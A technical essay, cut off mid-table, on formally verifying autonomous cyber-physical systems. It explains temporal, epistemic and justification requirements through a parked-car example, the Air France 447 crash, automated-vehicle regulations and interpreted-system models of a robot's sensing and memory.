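# Verifying Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems for Knowledge and Justified Decisions

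## What model checking proves, and why its requirements have mostly been temporal

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include driverless cars, surgical robots and airborne collision-avoidance systems. The software runs in steps, such as reading a sensor and then choosing an action, while the physical process changes continuously. Their interaction causes much of the difficulty in showing that such a system is safe. Testing helps, but it covers only the executions that somebody thought to run. Model checking automatically checks whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a formula, and it covers every execution the model allows.

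For most of the method's history, the formula has expressed a temporal property, which is a requirement on the order or timing of events, such as "a collision never happens". Autonomous vehicles and robots have other requirements too. A car may have to know that a lane is clear before it pulls out. A drone's operator may want to keep its destination hidden from anyone watching the flight. After an accident, investigators will ask whether the machine had an acceptable reason to act as it did. Logics for such requirements exist, and many extend temporal logic, so the temporal case comes first.

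### A car and a parked vehicle

*Bayesian Hybrid Automata* (Kröger and Fränzle, 2022) uses a traffic situation small enough to work through by hand. An autonomous car, the "ego" car, drives toward a parked vehicle, the obstacle, which may jut into the lane. Dense oncoming traffic rules out swerving, so the ego car must either pass or stop. The positions of the ego car and the obstacle are $x_E$ and $x_O$ along the road, and $y_E$ and $y_O$ across it. The ego car has room to pass exactly when $y_E > y_O$. At the start $x_E = 0$, $x_O = 73.75$ and $y_E = 6.875$, and only $x_E$ changes.

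Their model of the car is a hybrid automaton, which combines discrete modes with differential equations for continuous change. It has two modes. The car moves at speed 1 in *run* ($\dot{x}_E = 1$) and stands still in *stop* ($\dot{x}_E = 0$). A clock triggers a measurement of $y_O$ every time unit. The automaton switches to *stop* when the measured value is at least $y_E$, and back to *run* when it is smaller. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) calls each switch a jump and each stretch of continuous change between switches a flow.

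A trace is the record of one complete execution. If $y_O = 5$, the trace records one long drive in which the car draws level with the obstacle at time 73.75. If $y_O = 8$, the first measurement sends the automaton to *stop*, and the car never leaves position 0.

### Never collide, eventually pass

Linear temporal logic (LTL) states requirements on a single trace. To the usual "and", "or" and "not" it adds a few operators about time. $\Box\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later point, and $\Diamond\varphi$ that it holds now or at some later point. $X\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds in the next state, and $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ that $\psi$ eventually holds and $\varphi$ holds until then. A system satisfies an LTL formula when all its traces do. The two requirements on the ego car become:

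- never collide: $(y_E \le y_O) \rightarrow \Box(x_E < x_O)$
- eventually pass: $(y_E > y_O) \rightarrow \Diamond(x_E \ge x_O)$

Kröger and Fränzle write both in a branching-time relative of LTL that puts "on all paths" in front of each operator, but the difference from LTL doesn't matter here. Computer scientists call "never collide" a safety property (nothing bad ever happens) and "eventually pass" a liveness property (something good eventually happens). A finite piece of trace ending at the crash is enough to refute the safety property, while refuting the liveness property takes a complete trace on which the car never gets past.

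LTL treats states and time as discrete, so it applies only to discrete abstractions of a physical system, as Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*. For the ego car, rounding the position to whole units is enough. When the lane is clear, a model checker starts at position 0, follows the steps to position 74, and confirms that every trace reaches it. When the lane is blocked, it finds that position 0 leads only back to itself, which completes its search of the model. If a programmer had reversed the comparison, so that the car drove on exactly when it should stop, the same search would reach position 74 with the lane blocked, and the model checker would return that trace as a counterexample.

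Model checking proves properties of a model. Kröger and Fränzle find that their simplest automaton satisfies both requirements, but they call this result optimistic because the automaton treats every measurement as the true value. A later version includes sensor noise. In an earlier project, Webster and others checked a model of an unmanned aircraft against three passages from the British Rules of the Air. Sogokon and colleagues note that any such check is meaningful only if the formulas match the intended meaning of the rules' English text and the model matches the aircraft.

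"Eventually" also demands very little. A car that waits a week before passing satisfies the formula. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL), whose formulas compare real-valued signals with numbers and attach time bounds to the temporal operators. A timed version of the passing requirement is

$$(y_E > y_O) \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,80]}(x_E \ge x_O)$$

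that is, if there is room, the car draws level within 80 time units. The ego car needs 73.75, so the formula holds; with a bound of 70 it would fail. Bounds can nest. In an example from a later paper by Maler and Ničković, a signal's absolute value must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger rises it must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. Sogokon and colleagues note that STL began as a language for monitoring signals, not for proving things about systems. A monitor examines one recorded trace and needs no model, but its verdict covers that trace alone.

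### Knowledge, belief and justification

None of these formulas mentions what the car can tell about its surroundings. To add that, a verifier picks an agent, which may be any component, person or outside observer to which the model ascribes observations. Two situations are indistinguishable for the agent when it has the same observations in both. The agent knows $\varphi$ when $\varphi$ is true in every situation it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Raimondi, in *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, gives the formal clause, with $M$ for the model, $s$ for the actual state and $\sim$ for the agent's relation of indistinguishability:

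$$M, s \models K\varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad M, s' \models \varphi \ \text{ for all } s' \text{ such that } s \sim s'$$

Suppose the ego car's sensor rounds $y_O$ down to a whole number. A true value of 6.2 leaves room to pass and a true value of 6.9 does not, yet both produce the reading 6. On that reading the car does not know that the lane is clear, even when it is. On a reading of 5 the car does know, because every value that rounds down to 5 is below 6.875. This notion of knowledge is demanding, as Raimondi says, because it implies that the agent knows every tautology, and knows which things it knows and which it does not. The clause concerns which situations the readings rule out, and does not require anything resembling human knowing inside the car's computer.

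Belief is what an agent takes to be true. It may be false, and it may come in degrees. Suppose a car reads 6 and all true values between 6 and 7 are equally likely. The car can then assign a probability of 87.5% to the lane being clear. If it takes the lane to be clear on that basis and the true value is 6.9, it is wrong.

Justification concerns the evidence or reasons behind a belief or decision. One car may pass because its sensor read 5, and another because its faulty program ignores the sensor and always makes it pass. On a clear road the two cars move identically, so a formula about positions and times cannot distinguish them. Sogokon and colleagues observe that anyone who intends to treat an autonomous system like a human may want to reason about its beliefs to judge whether its actions are justified.

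### Why temporal requirements came to dominate

The dominance of temporal requirements is well documented, at least for robots. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024 and found that 130 used model checking. In its tally of the logics used to state properties, 90 of 132 entries are temporal logic and another 21 are probabilistic temporal logic. The tally does not count logics that combine time and knowledge as temporal logic or give them their own row, so any papers using them are presumably among the 17 entries for "other logics". The survey acknowledges a bias in its search terms, which included "model checking", "runtime verification" and "theorem proving", so methods not named in the search may look rarer than they are. But an earlier survey that used a different method, *Formal Specification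 and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2018), also found mostly state-transition models and temporal properties. The exceptions it lists include a project on underwater vehicles that used MCMAS, a model checker with knowledge operators, and another in which a robot working with people predicted its partners' plans from a logical account of their beliefs and intentions.

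The causes are less certain. Nobody appears to have measured them, and the explanations in the literature are mostly the opinions of people who work in the field.

Raimondi's explanation is based on the structure of the models. A temporal model consists of states and a relation $t$ that links each state to its possible successors. A program supplies that relation directly, because each step it can take is a pair of states in $t$, and the set of all its possible executions is the model. The program does not supply the relation $\sim$. The equations of the parked-car example determine where the ego car will be one time unit from now, but they don't determine whether the car can tell $y_O = 6.2$ from $y_O = 6.9$. Somebody has to add a model of observation that specifies which variables each agent sees, how precisely, and whether it remembers what it saw earlier. Raimondi describes a standard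 way to do this, in which each agent has a local state and cannot distinguish two global states that give it the same local state. He rightly hedges his explanation with "probably", since he offers no evidence about why engineers chose as they did. But the technical difference is real, and it means extra modelling work for anyone who wants to check knowledge.

Temporal logic also had an early start. Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about programs in 1977, and by 1999 there were enough temporal specifications in circulation to study as a population. In that year Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, reported on 555 specifications from at least 35 sources. They found that 511 of them, or 92%, fitted a small catalogue of patterns. Three patterns made up about 80% of the collection:

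| Pattern | Meaning | Specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Response | every P leads to a later Q | 245 |
| Universality | P holds throughout | 119 |
| Absence | P never happens | 85 |

"Never collide" is an absence pattern. "Eventually pass" is a response pattern when written as a standing rule that a clear lane always leads to passing. The catalogue was useful because temporal logic is hard to write. In one of the paper's examples, a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there. Writing this requirement in LTL takes several lines of nested operators, but with a template an engineer only has to fill in the events.

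The 92% doesn't show that engineers want only temporal requirements, because Dwyer and colleagues collected specifications written for finite-state verification tools. The input languages of these tools were typically temporal logics or regular expressions, so a requirement about knowledge had little chance of entering the sample. Notation also seems to affect what people ask for. Among specifications by the three researchers, their collaborators and their students, 5% of those written before the catalogue existed applied to only a limited stretch of an execution, compared with 33% of those written afterwards. Every one of the later specifications matched a pattern. The group was small and hardly neutral, but the result fits a plausible explanation that templates and tools steer people towards requirements that the templates and tools already handle.

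Tools for checking temporal requirements were already available. Raimondi names Spin and NuSMV as temporal model checkers mature enough for industrial development, and NASA's FRET translates restricted English into temporal logic. For continuous signals, *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes Signal Temporal Logic (STL) as a well-established formalism, and *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a library for monitoring STL formulas in cyber-physical systems and robotics. But a shortage of tools for checking knowledge cannot be the whole explanation for the focus on temporal requirements, because MCMAS has been available since 2004. Azaiez and colleagues guess that temporal properties are easier to explain to stakeholders.

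Certification may explain only part of why requirements have mostly been temporal. Raimondi has the impression that certification authorities, like software engineers, have concentrated on temporal specifications. But Sogokon and colleagues report that certification commonly relies on extensive simulation and testing, and that aerospace makes very limited use of temporal logic. If so, regulators are unlikely to have pushed engineers towards temporal logic, though they may have pushed them towards requirements on behaviour, which can be observed in tests. Sogokon and colleagues quote an aviation rule that requires anyone operating an aircraft to maintain vigilance "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". They treat it as a requirement of collision freedom, which is easy to formalise but omits the requirement to see other aircraft.

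### When even reachability is undecidable

To check that a cyber-physical system will "never collide", a tool must decide whether the system can reach a collision state. This is decidable for programs with finitely many states, but Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide it for hybrid automata in general. Reachability is decidable for timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks running at rate 1. They also proved that adding just one stopwatch, a variable that runs at rate 1 or 0 and keeps its value when paused, makes the problem undecidable. The proof encodes a simple computer with two counters, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

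The ego car's position is a stopwatch in this sense because it grows at rate 1 in *run*, holds still in *stop*, and never resets. The parked-car example is easy to settle by hand, but it belongs to a class for which no general procedure exists. Henzinger and colleagues also identified classes that are decidable. Their largest decidable class lets each variable change at any rate within a fixed interval, provided the model resets a variable whenever its interval changes and never compares two variables with different rate intervals. The parked-car example falls outside this class because the car's position does not reset when the driver brakes. As Mitra explains in *Reachability analysis*, undecidability means that no single method can automatically verify safety properties for every model in the unrestricted class.

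Researchers responded by over-approximating, or computing a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some others. If this larger set contains no collision, the system is safe; otherwise the analysis is inconclusive. In one variant of the example, the ego car drives for 68 time units at a speed between 0.95 and 1.05 before it stops short of a blocked lane. It ends between positions 64.6 and 71.4, safely short of 73.75. A coarser analysis that allows speeds from 0.9 to 1.1 puts it between 61.2 and 74.8 and raises a false alarm. Much of the work on hybrid systems has gone into keeping such sets tight without requiring too much computation. Sogokon and colleagues name SpaceEx, for linear dynamics, and Flow\*, which also handles nonlinear dynamics, among the more successful tools.

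The other way around the obstacle is to prove safety with a theorem prover, which needs more human guidance. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes differential dynamic logic, in which $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ holds after every run of a hybrid program $\alpha$. Continuous motion in such a program may end at any moment, so "after every run" can cover every moment during the motion. Platzer therefore compares the formula to $\Box P$. Researchers have used the KeYmaera X prover to verify ground robots, railway systems and the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The basic safety question in this work is again which physical states the system can reach.

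The undecidability theorem is proven, and the turn to over-approximation is documented. The claim that this difficulty kept researchers away from knowledge requirements is an inference, but a reasonable one, because $K\varphi$ is a claim about all the possible states that share an observation. That set is hard to compute when the reachable states can't be computed exactly.

### Highway driving in a 2026 logic

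A recent logic for cars shows the direction of much of the continuing work on richer requirements. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) divides a stretch of highway into a grid of cells and adds two families of operators to temporal logic. Spatial operators (Front, Back, Left and Right) refer to neighbouring cells. Naming operators refer to individual vehicles: $@_v\varphi$ evaluates $\varphi$ at the cell that vehicle $v$ occupies, and $\downarrow v\,\varphi$ stores the current cell under the name $v$. The word "hybrid" in the title refers to these names, as it does in modal logic, and not to hybrid automata, and the logic contains no differential equations.

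By convention SV is the subject vehicle and POV is another vehicle. "Never collide" becomes

$$\Box\, @_{SV}\, \neg POV$$

or, at every time, the cell that SV occupies is not the cell that POV occupies. The parked vehicle needs one more formula, $@_{POV} \downarrow v' \,\Box\, @_{POV}\, v'$, which stores POV's cell at the start and requires POV to be there ever after. A longer formula describes safe following: at each step POV stays put or advances one cell, and SV advances if the cell ahead is free of POV and otherwise waits. Plain LTL could encode all this with a separate proposition for every vehicle in every cell, at the price of enormous formulas. The grid has a cost too. A vehicle that juts 20 centimetres into the lane either fills a cell or does not.

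Tulcan and colleagues wrote three checking algorithms. The baseline generates every possible trace up to a chosen length and tests each one. Two vehicles on a grid of 5 by 3 cells have 225 possible arrangements per time step, so there are about 577 billion five-step traces. The second algorithm discards arrangements that break stated assumptions. The third also uses assumptions about motion, which provide most of the gain. If each vehicle can only stay put or move one cell forward, at most 57,600 traces remain. In tests on following, crossing an intersection, overtaking and joining a platoon, the baseline exceeded a ten-minute limit on the larger cases, while the third algorithm scaled much further. A fifth scenario, avoiding a road hazard, was designed to offer no useful assumptions, and the refinements did not help.

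These algorithms return traces that satisfy a formula, which suits their intended use of generating test cases offline. A verifier can also use them to search for traces that violate a requirement. If they find none, the requirement holds for every trace that meets the assumptions, up to the chosen length, but this does not prove that it holds for all time.

The logic has no knowledge operator. Its "viewpoint" is only the cell at which a formula is evaluated, and moving it to SV's cell adds no information about what SV's sensors can detect. The formula $\Box\,@_{SV}\,\neg POV$ has the same truth value whether POV is visible to SV or hidden behind a lorry. Stored names give a formula access to past positions but do not represent whether any vehicle remembers them. To state that SV changes lane only when it knows the lane is empty, the logic would need a relation between traces that look the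 same to SV.

Other current work does include the vehicle's own information in the model. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) adds the vehicle's estimate of its position, and the uncertainty of that estimate, to the state used in reachability analysis. In one simulated test, a car steers past an obstacle while the noise in its measurements varies with its position. A safety filter built on the analysis had no collisions in 2,000 runs. A conventional filter with a fixed safety margin collided in 0.15% of them, and a rival method that also accounts for uncertainty collided in 1.2%. The analysis uses the estimate to help the car satisfy a temporal requirement, that it never hits the obstacle.

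## Deciding whether a requirement concerns behaviour, knowledge or reasons

The wording of a requirement is a poor guide to the logic it needs. "The car shall be aware of parked vehicles" may only mean that the car must not hit them, in which case temporal logic is enough, or it may mean what it literally says. A verifier can usually find out by asking these questions in order:

1. Would a complete recording of where everything was and what everything did always settle whether the system broke the requirement? If so, the requirement concerns behaviour.
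2. If not, does the verdict depend on which situations some agent could rule out? Then the requirement is epistemic, and the verifier has to name the agent, the fact, and whether the agent must know it or must not.
3. Could two systems behave alike, with agents that have the same observations, and one of them still be at fault because of what it based its decision on? Then the requirement concerns justification.

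The table applies the questions to five requirements on the car from the parked-vehicle example. *Clear* means there is room to pass ($y_E > y_O$), *pass* is the car's decision to drive past the obstacle, and *need* means the operator must take over. The subscript on $K$ identifies the agent. The five-second deadline is only an example.

| Requirement | Concerns | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| The car never collides | behaviour | $\neg clear \rightarrow \Box(x_E < x_O)$ |
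| It passes only if it knows the lane is clear | knowledge | $\Box(pass \rightarrow K_{car}\,clear)$ |
| It passes only on acceptable evidence | reasons | none in temporal or epistemic logic |
| Its operator knows when to take over | knowledge | $\Box(need \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,5]} K_{op}\,need)$ |
| An outsider never learns its destination | knowledge (secrecy) | $\Box\,\neg K_{out}(dest = d)$ for every $d$ |

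To illustrate the evidence requirement, suppose the car has a camera and also receives radio messages from the parked vehicle, but its owner accepts only the camera as grounds for passing. Both sources report 5. If one car's program acts on the camera and another's acts on the message, both cars have the same information and both pass, but only the first obeys the rule. An engineer could reveal the difference by changing the camera reading and keeping the message fixed, but somebody must still specify which sources count. In justification logic, which a later section covers, the evidence is part of the formula.

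Taken literally, the last formula forbids an outsider from ever seeing the car arrive, so a real specification would probably require secrecy only until arrival. The specification may also allow partial knowledge. Raimondi formalises a protocol in which three cryptographers find out whether one of them paid for dinner. If one did, each of the others knows that somebody at the table paid, but not who. A similar formula would let an onlooker learn that the car is going to one of three hospitals, but not which.

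The operator requirement is the easiest to confuse with a behavioural one. "An alarm sounds within a second of the need arising" is a temporal property that engineers can test, but the test does not show whether the person who hears the alarm then knows what is wrong.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation investigators, the BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The left display showed the wrong airspeed for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54, and the right display for at most 61. The engines worked normally throughout, and the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs.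 But the pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 of those seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it and the crew never identified the stall. The BEA considers it possible that the pilot flying believed the aircraft was going too fast, which the noise and vibration could have suggested. Fifty-one seconds after the warning began, he said he had the impression "we have speed" and pulled the thrust back to idle. But he had earlier set maximum thrust, which is a response to a stall. The BEA concludes that he mixed "antagonistic actions" suited to opposite problems.

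*Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, which describes a project on verifying such systems, gives a different account of the crash. It says that one pilot apparently believed the aircraft was flying too fast, the other believed it was stalling, and their actions cancelled out. The BEA's findings do not support this. The BEA attributes the conflicting actions to one pilot and describes his colleague as increasingly unable to understand the situation and perhaps also doubtful of the warning. The accident is still a good argument for taking beliefs into account, though a less simple one.

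The crew also received no message that the aircraft's computers had detected inconsistent speed measurements. The displays listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, one pilot called out that they had lost the speeds, but neither pilot connected this to the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

The stall warning was ambiguous because it could be silent in a very deep stall as well as in normal flight. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software treated the angle of the wings to the air as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the measurement valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

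For those 54 seconds, the aircraft met a behavioural requirement that the warning sound near a stall. The obvious epistemic replacement, a requirement that the pilot *knows* about the stall, is also problematic because $K$ formally represents what he could work out from the cockpit, which may differ from what he concluded. The BEA found that the angle was beyond the warning's threshold whenever the warning sounded, so a model that counts the warning among the pilot's observations and contains no false alarms would imply that he knew the threshold had been crossed. Verifying what a startled pilot actually concludes requires modelling belief as well. The later discussion of degrees of belief covers Raimondi's formula for a pilot who gives an actual stall too little credence.

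### Why one trace cannot settle what an agent knows

Question 2 is based on the assumption that a recording of one execution may not determine what an agent knows. Two traces are enough to prove this. A requirement is a trace property if there is a set $P$ of acceptable traces such that a system meets the requirement exactly when all its traces are in $P$. Every LTL formula defines such a set.

Take the car with the rounding sensor again. The sensor reads 6 both in trace $a$, where $y_O = 6.2$ and the lane is clear, and in trace $b$, where $y_O = 6.9$ and the lane is blocked. Now consider the requirement that, after its first reading, the car knows whether the lane is clear:

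$$K_{car}\,clear \;\vee\; K_{car}\,\neg clear$$

- In a system whose only trace is $a$, the lane is clear in every situation the car cannot distinguish from the actual one, so the car knows that it is clear. The requirement holds, and $a$ must be in $P$.
- In a system whose only trace is $b$, the car knows by the same reasoning that the lane is blocked. The requirement holds, and $b$ must be in $P$.
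- In a system with both traces, the reading 6 leaves both possibilities open. The car knows neither, and the requirement fails, although both traces are in $P$.

So no such set $P$ exists. Adding $b$ did not change trace $a$, yet the car lost its knowledge on $a$. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives a similar example. Alice sends Bob a message at time 1, and it arrives at time 2. Alice knows at time 2 that it has arrived if messages always take one step, but not if they can get lost, even though the run is the same.

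If an engineer adds a new sensor fault to the model, old traces that satisfied "never collide" still satisfy it, but the car may no longer know things it knew on those traces. Removing traces can break secrecy, even though it cannot break any trace property. For example, an onlooker who cannot tell a trip to the hospital from a trip to the airport may learn the destination once a software update restricts airport trips to a different road. Requirements like these are hyperproperties, properties of a whole set of traces that cannot in general be checked one trace at a time. The section on finite models covers logics for them.

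### Moses's objection

The distinction between behaviour and knowledge may seem less important because an engineer can often ensure that a car has the required knowledge without mentioning it in the requirement. Suppose she ignores $K$ and verifies only that the car never decides to pass when the lane is blocked. If the car bases its decisions on its own readings, it must know the lane is clear whenever it decides to pass.

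Moses calls this the knowledge of preconditions principle. Its terms have exact meanings:

- An agent's *local state* is the information available to it when it chooses what to do.
- An action is *conscious* if the local state completely determines whether the agent performs it. The word implies nothing about awareness.
- A fact $\varphi$ is a *necessary condition* for an action if $\varphi$ is true at every moment, in every trace of the system, at which the agent performs the action.

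By the theorem, if $\varphi$ is a necessary condition for a conscious action, then so is $K\varphi$. To see why, suppose the car passes only when the lane is clear, and consider any moment at which it passes. Its local state is the same at every moment it cannot distinguish from this one, so it passes at those moments too. The lane must therefore be clear at all of them, which is what it means for the car to know that the lane is clear.

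The converse holds because an agent can only know what is true. If the decision to pass is conscious, a system therefore satisfies $\Box(pass \rightarrow K_{car}\,clear)$ exactly when it satisfies $\Box(pass \rightarrow clear)$, so the second requirement in the table reduces to a temporal one. If the car passes on a reading of 6, an ordinary model checker will find trace $b$, in which the car passes while the lane is blocked. Once an engineer changes the program to pass only on readings of 5 or less, the temporal check succeeds and the knowledge requirement holds too.

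Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers with good credit. Alice has plenty of money, but the machine cannot reach the bank, so it refuses her. The bank's rule concerns only the state of her account, but the machine cannot follow it without knowing that state.

The principle extends to groups. Suppose several cars in a convoy must brake at exactly the same moment, and only after one of them has received a stop signal. If braking is a conscious action for each car, Moses proves that the signal is common knowledge among them when they brake, meaning that every car knows of it, every car knows that every car knows, and so on to any depth. For actions that must happen in order, he derives nested knowledge. If car 1 may move only after the signal, and car 2 only after car 1, then car 2 knows that car 1 knows of the signal when it moves. This result also requires that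 each car remembers having moved and that the signal, once given, stays given. In both cases, a verifier who has checked the timing does not need to check the knowledge separately. The designer still has to make that knowledge attainable, which may be difficult or, on some networks, impossible.

I would not call this a minor objection; it removes the requirement that researchers most often use to motivate epistemic logic for cars.

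The theorem requires the car's local state to determine its actions, which fails if the car makes random choices or if a scheduler it cannot observe decides when it moves. Moses notes that the theorem as stated does not cover asynchronous systems, though variants do. The necessary condition must also hold without exception. If sensor noise leads the car to pass a blocked lane once in a million attempts, a clear lane is not a necessary condition for passing, and the theorem gives no weaker conclusion about what the car probably knows.

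### Requirements that do not reduce

A car that always stops satisfies $\Box(pass \rightarrow clear)$ without detecting anything. A requirement that the car find out whether the lane is clear, for example within two seconds of coming into range, involves no action, so the theorem does not apply to it. The two-trace proof used a requirement of this kind, and the "see" in the see-and-avoid rule for aircraft is another.

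The theorem also concerns only what must be true before an agent acts, not when it ought to act. Suppose the car must pass whenever it knows the lane is clear, or $\Box(K_{car}\,clear \rightarrow pass)$. Replacing $K_{car}\,clear$ with $clear$ gives a much stricter rule. With the rounding sensor, the car would have to pass at $y_O = 6.2$ and stop for safety at 6.9, even though the sensor gives the same reading for both values.

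If a takeover is needed, the operator must know it, and this requirement involves no action by the operator. Verifying that the car requests a takeover only when one is necessary shows that the car knows of the need, but does not show that the operator does. As Air France 447 illustrates, it is also unsafe to assume that a person's modelled observations determine what that person does.

The theorem applies even less to secrecy, because it establishes only that agents know things, and secrecy requires that an onlooker not know something. A destination stays secret only if every trip has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but ends somewhere else. This requirement concerns pairs of traces, and it applies even if the onlooker does nothing.

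Some group knowledge also has no link to coordinated action. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if its members could establish it by pooling their observations. A cockpit designer might require that whenever the crew and the computers together have distributed knowledge that an airspeed fault caused the other failures, the pilot flying soon knows it:

$$\Box(D_G\,\varphi \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,5]} K_{PF}\,\varphi)$$

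Here $G$ is the group, $D_G$ stands for its distributed knowledge, $PF$ is the pilot flying and $\varphi$ is the fact about the fault. The formula is not equivalent to any condition on when the pilot moves the controls.

$K$ does not represent the source of evidence, so it cannot express a requirement about that source. The car that relied on the radio message knew the lane was clear, provided such messages are always true in the model. In a model where obstacles never block the lane, even a car with no sensors knows that the lane is clear, and both the temporal check and the epistemic check would approve that car.

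### What the rules for automated vehicles require

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft UN Regulation on approving such vehicles is not yet in force. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object by the end of January 2027, according to a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July.

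The safety case is the closest these rules come to requiring reasons. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as a structured argument from evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, similarly provide for assessing the manufacturer's safety concept and reporting data from vehicles in use. But a safety case justifies releasing a vehicle and does not give the vehicle's reason for an individual decision, such as passing a particular van.

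Vehicle records provide evidence closer to individual decisions. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares the data storage system in an automated vehicle to an aircraft's black box. The system logs time-stamped flags for whether the automated system was in control, when it began an emergency manoeuvre, and whether it asked the user to take over. A May 2026 proposal for the parallel global technical regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specifies images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. Investigators could use such data to establish what happened and some of what the car could see. The flags do not record why the car acted. Because the log is a single trace, investigators would also need a model of the sensors to work out what the car knew.

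The provisions on human awareness mostly concern attention. UN rules for driver assistance systems, also on EUR-Lex, make drivers responsible for the vehicle and require them to monitor their surroundings and the system at all times. EU rules on distraction warnings, in a text from the Council of the EU, require the warning system to monitor whether the driver is looking at specified areas. For automated vehicles, an April 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) defines the "driving task relevant area" as a set of zones comprising the mirrors, side windows, windscreen and instrument display. A glance at one zone may be enough, depending on the situation.

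A camera can check where somebody is looking, so the gaze provisions are behavioural under question 1. Gaze is a sensible proxy for knowledge, since a driver who never looks at the road is unlikely to know what is on it. But people can look without learning what they need to know, as the pilots of Air France 447 did with their instruments. To turn "permanently monitor" into an epistemic requirement, a verifier would have to decide which facts the driver must know, how soon the driver must know them, and what the driver can learn from a glance at each zone.

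## Modelling what an agent can observe and remember

The interpreted system is the usual framework for adding observation and memory to a model. A robot with an inaccurate sensor is a convenient first example.

The robot example comes from research on motion planning. *Towards knowledge-level analysis of motion planning* (Brafman, Latombe and Shoham, 1993) looked for a stopping rule for robots whose movements and sensors are both uncertain. The three continued the work with Yoram Moses in *Knowledge as a Tool in Motion Planning and Uncertainty* (1994). The manual for UNSW's model checker for knowledge, *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* (2014), summarises the example. The robot starts at position 0 in an endless corridor whose positions are the natural numbers, and it must stop at 2, 3 or 4. At each step it moves forward by one or stays where it is, and it cannot control which. Its sensor gives the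 position with an error of at most 1. The robot's only action is to halt, which stops it instantly.

Lecture slides from UNSW split the task into two temporal requirements:

- safety: $\Box(halted \rightarrow position \in \{2,3,4\})$
- liveness: $\Diamond\, halted$

A stopping rule is sound if it guarantees that the robot stops only in the goal, and complete if it guarantees that the robot eventually stops there. Completeness also requires assuming that the robot does not stay in one place forever without halting, since a robot stranded at position 0 can never stop in the goal.

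### Interpreted systems

According to Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, three groups of researchers developed interpreted systems independently. An interpreted system has these parts:

- *Local states.* Each agent has a set of them, and so does the environment, which covers everything else. Here the robot's local state is its current reading. The environment's local state is the true position and whether the robot has halted.
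- *Actions.* The robot can halt or do nothing. The environment moves the robot by 0 or 1 and chooses a sensor error of −1, 0 or 1.
- *Protocols.* A protocol lists the actions that an agent may take in each of its local states. One protocol for the robot is to halt when the reading is at least 3 and otherwise do nothing.
- *Transitions.* These determine the next global state from the current one and everybody's actions. A global state $g$ consists of the local states of all agents and the environment.

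Starting from the initial state and following the transitions gives the reachable global states. Two of them are indistinguishable for agent $i$ when its local state, $l_i$, is the same in both:

$$g \sim_i g' \quad\text{iff}\quad l_i(g) = l_i(g')$$

The robot therefore knows it is in the goal if every *reachable* state with the same reading has a position from 2 to 4. Its protocol can use only its local state, so the robot cannot act on information it lacks. If the protocol allows exactly one action in each local state, all the robot's actions are conscious in Moses's sense, and his theorem applies.

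The verifier's choice of local state determines what the agent can know, and a careless choice can make the sensor irrelevant. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a version in which the robot's state contains its position, its reading and whether it has halted. Taken literally, this means the robot always knows its exact position, however bad the sensor. This may not matter for their purposes, because they study how many robots a check has to include, and their sample formula concerns what one robot knows about another's position. But the model could not be used to study how sensor noise affects what a robot knows about its own position.

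### Memoryless, with a clock, or with perfect recall

The MCK manual defines several ways to build a local state from observations. In the table, $o_m$ is the reading at step $m$. The last column applies when the robot never halts and its latest reading is 4.

| Observer | Local state at step $m$ | Positions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | $o_m$ | 3, 4, 5 |
| With a clock | $(m, o_m)$ | 3 at step 3; 3 and 4 at step 4; 3, 4 and 5 later |
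| Perfect recall | $(o_0, \dots, o_m)$ | at most 3 and 4, if all earlier readings were below 3 |

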